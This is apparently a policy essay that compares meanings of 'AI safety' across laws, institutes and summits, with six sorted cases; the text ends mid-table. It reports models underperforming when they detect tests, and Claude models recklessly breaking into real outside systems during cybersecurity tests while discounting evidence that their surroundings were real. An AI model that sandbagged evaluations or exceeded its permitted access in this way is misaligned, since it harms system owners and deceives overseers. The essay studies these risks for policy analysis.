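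Londono has a point about cost, since a developer that reports one incident to two states on different deadlines does extra work that protects nobody. SB 53 offers a milder remedy by letting California accept a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own. A developer that meets the federal standard then doesn't have to follow the state's reporting rules as well.

Which state laws Congress would pre-empt depends on how it defines "AI safety". If it pre-empted only state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, it would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave the laws on chatbots and dismissals in force. If it pre-empted every state law on "AI safety" in the governor's sense, it could override all of them, and a federal law about weapons and cyberattacks might not replace them. People who suffer thin harms would be worst off if the federal law used a narrow definition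 in its new duties and a broad one in its pre-emption clause.

The most recent bills avoid that danger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that were before Congress on 4 December. None would pre-empt stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, which neither California nor New York has:

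- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and allow officials to limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before the release of an advanced model and rely on independent organisations for testing.
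- The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

### A hazard scale for AI

A proposal from November 2026 goes further than SB 53 on the question the state law leaves to companies, namely how dangerous a model has to be before it needs a given precaution. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* names no author, and the news site Washington Sun hosts a copy. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is an outline rather than a bill, and has three parts:

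1. Federal agencies would create a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level, and publish it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.
2. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to check the safeguards while the models are being built.
3. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to meet standards like those for weapons. Contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties and lawsuits.

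The third part addresses much of what Khlaaf and Myers West say about military AI, since it would require documented risk assessments and independent tests before deployment. The outline adds that protections written for makers of conventional weapons can currently shield AI companies when their models fail.

Its scope is as narrow as SB 53's. The examiners would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions. If they found that a model was biased against women, they would have no mandate to act. Congress may find such an inspectorate easier to approve because nobody could accuse it of policing speech.

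The hazard scale is modelled on the categories for American nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. For an AI model, inspectors would have to measure what it can do, and a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test. Examiners who watch a model throughout its development would be more likely to notice this than testers who receive it a week before release. But a company would still have reason to dispute its model's level, since a higher level would mean more expensive safeguards and perhaps launching later than its competitors.

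## How public institutions moved from safety to security

The American government has a body that tests frontier models with the developers' consent, on a budget of about $10 million a year. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice since. Britain's institute and the international network that the two countries helped to found have each changed their names once. None of the new names contains the word "safety". An organisation's name and its work can change independently, so a new name alone does not show what else changed.

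### Four summits

The international AI summits also dropped "safety" from their names. The first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was the AI Safety Summit. Later hosts called theirs the AI Seoul Summit (May 2024), the AI Action Summit (Paris, February 2025) and the AI Impact Summit (New Delhi, February 2026).

The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed at Bletchley on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration lists "safety" as one of many matters that need attention, alongside human rights, fairness, privacy and bias. A separate paragraph covers the "particular safety risks" of frontier models, which people might misuse or lose control of, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The countries called the listed matters "critically important", but their agenda for further work covers only frontier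 AI, so they agreed to nothing specific on problems such as bias.

At the Seoul summit, safety became one of three aims in a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Many of the company frameworks on weapons and cyberattacks grew out of these promises. The summit therefore did more than the one at Bletchley to address the concerns of people who fear catastrophe, even though its declaration gave safety less prominence.

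The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has neither "safety" nor "security" in its title, and it applies only to civil uses of AI. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed it. Business Standard (2025) describes its approach as human-centric, rights-based and ethical, and says it calls for reducing inequality and helping developing countries. Much of this would count as AI safety under the broad conception, but the hosts used other terms.

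The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about opportunity, and he warned against excessive regulation. The British government said it didn't sign because the statement didn't deal adequately with national security.

A year later in New Delhi, the US and China both signed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). It opens with the principle "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" and is mainly about sharing AI's benefits. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) quotes the declaration's sentence on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", a phrase that omits "safe", and reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

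Companies had signed "Safety Commitments" in Seoul, but in New Delhi they signed the New Delhi Frontier AI *Impact* Commitments. These cover data on how people use AI and tests of how well models work in different languages. A Tamil-speaking patient may be safer with a model tested in Tamil, but neither commitment would keep a dangerous model off the market. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) still lists them under the heading "A pair of safety commitments".

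The declarations gained signatories as they demanded less. Bletchley had 28 countries, Paris 58 and New Delhi 86.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

The word "safety" returned to the title of an international text on 9 November 2026, after a summer in which AI models had broken into real computer systems. President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and some signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as the first signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives a later list, which adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain.

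The Paris Call focuses on two kinds of danger. One is misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is risk from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". It doesn't mention the matters that Bletchley listed alongside safety, such as bias, fairness and privacy. "Safety" therefore returned with a narrower meaning than many governments had given it in 2023.

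The signatories made several promises:

- They will build a common framework for testing frontier models and publish the results that aren't sensitive in a standard format.
- Developers will have a way to shut down any model they control, even during training.
- Governments and companies will share information about serious cyber incidents and about incidents in which people lose control of an AI system.
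- Governments will offer confidential channels to employees who want to report a danger.

Developers also acknowledged the problem of "abliteration", which means altering a published model's weights so that it stops refusing requests.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so a company could test a model by the common method, get an alarming result and release the model anyway. The signatories did commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this requires nothing in a country without such standards. The US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

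French readers would find it harder to tell which subject had returned, because the title of the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) has one noun, *sécurité*, where the English version has two. The appeal does distinguish safety from security in its first sentence, which calls for AI that is both *sûre* (safe) and *sécurisée* (secure).

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A Secretary-General can't enforce such a deadline, and the two countries whose companies build most of the leading models had just stayed out of a declaration that didn't set one.

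### Britain's institute

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the task of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced models, do research and share what it learned. It wouldn't regulate anybody or certify any model as safe. The government expected its first tests to cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, meaning abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, such as knowledge of biology or skill at hacking.
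- **Societal impacts**, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased answers, discrimination and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security**, meaning how well a model's safeguards stand up to people who try to break them.
- **Loss of control**, including a model's ability to deceive the people in charge of it or make copies of itself.

This is close to the broad conception of AI safety, but it applies only to the most advanced models. It also included security from the start, since the government wrote that "AI safety and security are in scope".

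Some of the institute's early methods would suit either name, because they test for risks that can be classed as safety or security problems. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes tests of "human uplift", which measure how much more harm a person could do with an AI model than with existing tools such as internet search. For instance, testers might give one group of novices a chatbot and another only a search engine, then compare their plans for making a poison.

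Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. He said the institute's work "won't change", but his letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later described some changes (Kyle, 2025). The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department were addressing. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crime and security. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

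At the end of the letter, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report to warn that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The word "security" doesn't obviously cover the first kind of risk.

#### Did the work change?

The institute's later research is a better test than either the announcement or the letter. The AI Security Institute gives seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. They compare with the earlier documents as follows:

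| Subject | First remit, 2023 | Kyle's letter, 2025 | Examples of research areas since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included | Cyberattacks |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not among the first priorities | Included | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Included | Included, as a risk for the future | Alignment, control and autonomy |
| Manipulation | Included | Not mentioned | Human influence |
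| Privacy | Included | Not mentioned | Not listed |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Ruled out as a focus | Not listed |

Kyle's claim holds up well for loss of control. Three of the seven areas concern whether models behave as intended and whether people can control them if they don't, which is much of what people who fear an AI takeover want studied. The institute also tried to find out why an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a July 2026 test, as part of its published research on the incident. It would have had less reason to investigate a model that no enemy had tampered with if it cared only about hostile states and criminals.

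The claim fails for bias. Privacy is less certain, because the institute offers its list only as examples. Biological weapons are also missing from the list, though they are central to the purpose Kyle described.

The extent of the loss is harder to judge, because the 2023 document was a plan and doesn't show that anyone ran many tests for discrimination. Kyle could also fairly say that the government hadn't abandoned the subject, since his department was paying for work on bias elsewhere. But that work doesn't fully replace the institute's. If a developer were about to release a model that marks down women's job applications, a laboratory that tested the model could warn the developer before release, while a programme that supports new ways to reduce bias might help employers correct the problem later.

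### America's institute becomes a centre

On 3 June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but promised that AI systems would remain secure by US national security standards.

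The centre stayed inside NIST, the standards agency, and was to make voluntary testing agreements with AI developers. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence.

The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks or very few. Nobody can demonstrate an AI takeover before it happens, but testers can demonstrate that a model deceives its supervisors, which is one of the abilities it would need to take over. None of Lutnick's three examples involves a model acting against its developer's wishes, though "such as" allows for other risks, including that one.

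The centre also had a new duty to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This clearly differed from a safety institute's work and could conflict with the centre's testing. If the centre finds that an American model can help a novice make nerve gas, a European regulator could cite the finding to argue for stricter rules, which the centre might then have to oppose.

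Observers disagreed about the change from the start. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". His group wanted Congress to fund the centre, so it had a reason to stress what both parties could support. In an opinion piece the day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory.

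For about a year, good evidence supported Carson's view. The old institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the centre made further agreements with developers in May 2026. The centre also published evaluations, including reports on Chinese models.

#### The June 2026 order

Then President Trump gave an important part of the job to other agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a process that works in four steps:

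1. Officials develop a classified set of tests that measure how capable AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also defends military networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
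4. The developer and the government together choose the partners, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers do.

Nothing in the process is compulsory, and the order rules out using it as a basis for licensing new models.

The order doesn't contain the word "safety" or mention biological weapons or loss of control. A model that could guide a novice through growing a deadly virus but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify as a covered frontier model. The treasury secretary, the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency lead the work. The order doesn't mention CAISI, though the officials in charge must consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST.

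This was a larger change than the renaming a year earlier. A civilian agency had been running unclassified tests for several kinds of danger. Under the order, an intelligence agency would use secret tests for one kind of danger to decide which models deserved special attention. The order also lets officials keep the threshold secret, which would prevent outsiders from judging whether it is too high.

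By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The centre had also lost two directors that year. The government fired the first within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

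### "Super intelligence"

The next renaming replaced the term "artificial intelligence" itself and had nothing to do with safety or security. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces it to July 2025, when Trump said he couldn't stand the word "artificial". In September 2026 he asked his followers on social media to vote on alternatives, then told the UN General Assembly that American documents would use "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" and, where the law allows, not to "acknowledge" the old term.

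Officials carried this out quickly:

- The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.
- NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is an old web page about AI under a new title, last edited the day after Trump signed the order.
- A State Department cable extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and job titles but left legal language and historical records alone, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, report.
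- On 13 November, when a reporter asked whether AI had caused a failure that grounded flights across the country, the homeland security secretary reminded him, "We call it 'SI' around here."

There is no sign that the order changed what the centre tests, but it makes one kind of danger harder to discuss. American officials now have to use "super intelligence" even for a spam filter, while Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" for a machine far beyond human intelligence. A government scientist who wants to warn about such a machine has to explain which meaning she intends, and readers may mistake a report on faulty scan-sorting software for a warning about a global catastrophe.

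### A voluntary safety pact

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They agreed to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment", to give the employees who oversee this enough authority, and to have a board committee review progress. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) adds that outside auditors should check that the controls work and that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

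The pact covers a risk that the June order left out. The order directed prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to attack computers. By September, the concern also included AI that attacks computers without being told to. Duball attributes the push for new safety measures to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack, and the plaintiffs argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is no defence. An official who dealt only with criminals and foreign spies could not have prevented such an attack, because neither carried it out.

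The pact's weakness is its enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but nothing happens to a company that breaks it. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and don't have to publish what the auditors find. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the pact was only "a start".

A government testing centre could check whether the companies keep their word, but the White House hasn't explained how it will monitor the companies. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

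Critics of the arrangement fear that officials could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Supporters think the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, might gain money and influence from being closer to the president. Both could happen, because the centre could gain influence inside the government without being independent of it. The public can usually see when a centre that publishes its results has come under pressure, for example if it withdraws a report, but this centre had already stopped publishing, so the public would have little evidence of any pressure.

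Trump has also created an AI "Super Intelligence Force", which he announced the week after his meeting with the companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The White House says he has asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

### The international network

The Bletchley Declaration called for an international network of research on "frontier AI safety". Governments launched one in San Francisco in November 2024 and named it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members included Japan, Singapore and Canada, which had each set up a safety institute.

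The network's original name no longer fitted its British member by early 2025, or its American member by that June. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' work but not its purpose, which makes it easier for governments with different aims to share methods. For example, a Japanese safety institute and an American centre for "super intelligence" can both use a good test of whether a model detects that it is being tested.

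The network's name is broad enough to cover one that tested only models' mathematical ability. In the Paris Call, governments and companies again gave its work a purpose, saying the network could help make evaluations of dangerous misuse and loss of control easier to compare between countries.

### A narrower scope or a safer label

These changes may mean that governments narrowed the range of harms they were willing to protect people from. Officials may also have dropped an unpopular word so that the work could continue. Both explanations may be true, since a new name can help some projects continue while leading to the end of others.

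The removal of bias as a subject is the best evidence for the first reading. Bias was in the British institute's original plan, and a minister removed it in the letter that explained the new name. It was also in the Bletchley Declaration but isn't in the Paris Call. Campaigners can hold an institute to a subject in its written remit, but not once a minister has ruled that subject out. This is a real change even if, as a defender of the institutes could argue, they were always mainly about extreme risks and had included bias for show.

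The British research on alignment and control is the best evidence for the second reading. If ministers had wanted an ordinary national security agency, they could have dropped this work as too speculative. They kept it, and after the incidents of 2026 it looks more useful than it did when they changed the name.

The new label protected the work only if the old one would have put it in danger. This is plausible in the United States, where the vice president had publicly dismissed "AI safety" and the commerce secretary associated the institute's past with censorship. It is less clear in Britain, where the Labour government had no evident wish to close an institute its Conservative predecessor had founded. The government may have wanted to please Washington, and the timing fits, but it had also just refused to sign the Paris statement because of national security, which suggests that ministers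 cared about the subject for its own sake.

America is also where the protection worked least well. The centre survived, kept its place in NIST and signed new agreements. But it then lost two directors and stopped publishing, and the NSA took the leading role in judging models' hacking abilities. These events happened in 2026, many months after the first renaming, so the new name probably didn't cause them, but it didn't prevent them either.

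Almost no politician will publicly oppose "security", which gives the term one advantage over "safety" for the people who do this work. But governments usually keep security work secret, and AI Now's Heidy Khlaaf feared from the start that scrutiny under that name would be superficial. The British institute has so far avoided the worst of these problems by publishing its research, even on a test of its own that went wrong. The American centre no longer publishes the reports that might show whether it still tests for anything beyond hacking and weapons.

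## Six cases sorted by each meaning

When a minister told the British institute not to focus on bias, that left one fewer body that might test for this kind of harm. Six cases, five of them real, show which harms a body might still test for.

Here, a case is "inside" a meaning of AI safety, a law, or an institution's remit if the wording clearly covers that kind of harm, even if the allegations are unproven. It is "disputed" if whether the wording covers it depends on a contested fact or reading. Each law is assessed as if the case had arisen where that law applies, since a death in Florida, for example, isn't a matter for EU regulators.

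### A companion chatbot and a boy's death

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose app lets people talk to invented characters. She alleged that her son had a months-long virtual emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot known as "Dany", according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. Other families brought similar suits. Fortune (2026) lists the legal claims as negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability.

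In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle without disclosing the terms or admitting liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement came before any court had decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

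The case fits the engineering conception because a death is physical harm, and the maker of a companion app can foresee that unhappy teenagers will use it. It also fits the broad conception and falls within the International AI Safety Report, which covers AI companions under human autonomy. It is outside the catastrophic conception because only one person died, and outside security because nobody attacked anything. SB 53 doesn't cover it, though California has other laws on companion chatbots.

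How EU law applies to this case is disputed. The AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, which does little for a user who already knows. The Act also bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit the vulnerability of children, in ways that cause significant harm. A family's lawyer could argue that an app designed to keep a child talking falls under this ban. The company could answer that it sells interactive fiction and never set out to distort anyone's behaviour. If the ban doesn't apply, not much else in the Act does, because companion chatbots aren't among its high-risk uses.

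The British institute's remit is disputed too. One of its research areas, "human influence", could include the effect of chatbots on people who confide in them, but the minister emphasised crime and national security in the 2025 letter.

### Job applicants against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI screening discriminates by race, age and disability. He relies on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and federal laws about age and disability, according to HR Dive.

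No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. The rulings so far concern who can sue and on what basis:

- The court rejected Mobley's argument that Workday is an employment agency. It found it plausible that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because they may have delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)).
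- In May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this as a "low bar".
- In June 2026 it ruled on a motion by Workday to dismiss the case. The law firm Duane Morris stresses that this wasn't a final ruling on the merits.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject wider classes that it said would "sweep in millions of applicants". The company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The hearing on the age group is scheduled for 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*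 (2026).

Workday's defence resembles the argument that safety isn't a property of a model. The company says that the lawsuit concerns three features, built by two companies using different data, and that each customer chooses which to switch on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. If Workday is right, one employer's use may discriminate while another's doesn't, and testing the software alone wouldn't reveal which. An applicant would then have to find out how a single employer's settings affected her. She would be worse off still if the employer could blame the software. In October 2026, a new Connecticut law barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

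The broad conception and EU law both cover the case, although the Act's rules on hiring aren't enforceable until December 2027. Whether the engineering conception covers it depends on the definition. The ISO/IEC definition leaves it out because a lost job opportunity isn't damage to health, property or the environment. Nancy Leveson's definition could include it as a loss that the people affected want to avoid.

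The other meanings of "AI safety" exclude the Workday case. Nobody attacked the software, and no one died. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias in 2026, and the British institute had stopped focusing on it the year before. Yet by Workday's own estimate, the people in the proposed classes outnumber the victims of the Minab strike many thousands of times over.

### Models that left their tests

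Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models. The British institute's test in July, in which a Claude model attacked a real software project, was separate.

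These are mostly the companies' own findings about themselves, though a company has little reason to invent a failure of this kind.

The case falls under the engineering conception because a safety engineer would recognise a barrier that failed. It falls under the catastrophic conception because of what it may indicate about future systems, however little damage it did. The broad conception and the International AI Safety Report both cover it, since the models malfunctioned. The British institute studies autonomy and control, and has investigated its own incident.

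Whether this case counts as security is disputed, for a reason that didn't arise in the earlier examples of misaligned agents. Lin and colleagues sort cases by whether somebody intended the harm. The testers intended an attack, but on a target they believed was simulated, so nobody intended the intrusion that the owners of the real systems suffered.

How EU law applies here is disputed because the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that it had planned a simulation. A regulator could reply that the model reached real companies or was already on sale, in which case the exemption wouldn't apply.

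This case is disputed under SB 53 because the law treats the risk and the incident differently. The law lists a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight among the causes of catastrophe, so a large developer's framework has to address that risk. But the developer probably doesn't have to report a break-in as a critical safety incident if nobody is injured and the model doesn't deceive the developer.

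### Criminals with AI agents

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the agency didn't consider them novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

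Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is a rise from fewer than seven a day to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes breaches whether or not AI was involved, so we can't tell from it how much of the rise AI caused.

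This case clearly falls under security and the broad conception. It also falls within the scope of the International AI Safety Report, which covers cyberattacks under malicious use, and the British institute's remit, which includes cyber misuse.

Whether the engineering conception covers this case is disputed. Under the ISO/IEC guide, suppliers should consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and this misuse was foreseeable. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't add safeguards to copies that criminals have already downloaded. The guide's definition of harm may also not include data theft.

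Whether the case counts under the catastrophic conception depends on which attacks one considers. The British agency described ordinary crimes committed faster. Newsweek reported on 5 December that the FBI had warned of AI-enabled campaigns targeting critical infrastructure around the world. People who accept Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk might include the ordinary crimes too, but people who mean a takeover by AI would leave them out.

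Whether EU law covers this case is disputed because the Code of Practice is about sophisticated attacks and the most capable models. A familiar kind of attack using a cheap open model could fall outside both categories, though an attack through resold access to a frontier model might not.

SB 53 leaves the case out. It covers expert help with weapons of mass destruction but not with hacking. It covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a criminal who directs an agent is overseeing it. The damage would also have to reach the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

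### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children, as Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security, a legal website, describes those buildings as a lawful military target.

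The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports the mission's conclusion that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. This is a finding by investigators, not a court's verdict. President Trump had said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

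American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform made by the company Palantir, as O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is one target about every 86 seconds on average, though the average doesn't show how long anybody spent checking the school. Accounts of Maven's part in this strike have changed over time:

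- In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that human error was likelier. Anthropic's Claude didn't directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.
- In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
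- In September, news organisations described an unreleased Pentagon review. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) names only the AI, but the article's summary also lists outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) likewise reports that both outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike.
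- In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts may all be true. The software could have recommended a site based on old data and warned that the data was old, and a hurried officer could have approved the strike anyway. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Even a full account may not show whether people working more slowly without Maven would have caught the mistake. O'Connor points out that in 1988, with no AI involved, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

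The case falls under the engineering conception on any of these accounts, if Maven was part of the process. Safety engineers judge a system as people use it, and they expect people in a hurry to ignore warnings, so they would treat a finding of human error as the start of their analysis.

Whether this case fits the broad conception is disputed, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition concerns harms "caused by AI systems". The case fits if officers relied too much on Maven, but arguably not if they would have bombed the same building from a paper list.

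People disagree about whether this is a security case because the word "security" has several meanings. Whether an army's targeting system works is a question of national security, as Khlaaf and Myers West insist. But this wasn't an attack on AI or a criminal's misuse of it, since nobody tampered with the software and the officers apparently didn't mean to hit a school.

The death toll is about three times California's threshold for a catastrophe, but people who hold the catastrophic conception usually have far larger disasters in mind. Military targeting is not among the International AI Safety Report's eight topics or the British institute's research areas. EU law and SB 53 exclude the case through their exemptions for governments.

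### A city that hands over its decisions

The last case is invented. A city government makes 1,000 kinds of decision, from mending roads to placing children in care. Each year it hands 5% of the kinds that people still make over to AI systems. It tests each system first, and each makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. Nobody breaks into the systems. After 20 years, AI makes about 640 of the 1,000 kinds of decision.

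By then, the officials who knew how to make those decisions have retired. Councillors can still vote to switch off any one system, but they rely on other systems to predict what would happen if they did. Residents who object to a decision get a polite and accurate explanation, but the decision seldom changes. Other cities, banks and ministries do the same.

The engineering conception, at least as engineers usually apply it, leaves this out because each system passes its own safety check. Security also leaves it out because there is no attacker, and SB 53 does not cover it because there is no single incident. EU law requires human oversight of some of these systems, such as those that decide who gets public benefits, but it does not cover the slow loss itself because it sets no limit on how many decisions a city may delegate in total.

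The other four verdicts are disputed:

- **Catastrophic conception:** Kulveit and colleagues would include the case if the loss of influence became permanent across society. People who picture catastrophe as an abrupt takeover would not, and the councillors can still, in principle, reverse course.
- **Broad conception:** it isn't obvious that residents have suffered a harm if their roads are better and they voted for the councillors who did this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves doubt that questions about legitimate power fit the language of harm.
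- **International AI Safety Report:** its topic of human autonomy is about people's ability to make informed choices, while its definition of loss of control requires systems that nobody controls. The city's systems do what the city tells them.
- **British institute:** "societal resilience" is one of its research areas, and could stretch to a city that no longer knows how to run itself.

### Where the cases fall

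| Case | Engineering | Catastrophic | Broad | Security | International AI Safety Report | EU law | SB 53 | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Inside | Outside | Inside | Outside | Inside | Disputed | Outside | Disputed |
| Hiring software | Disputed | Outside | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside | Outside | Outside |
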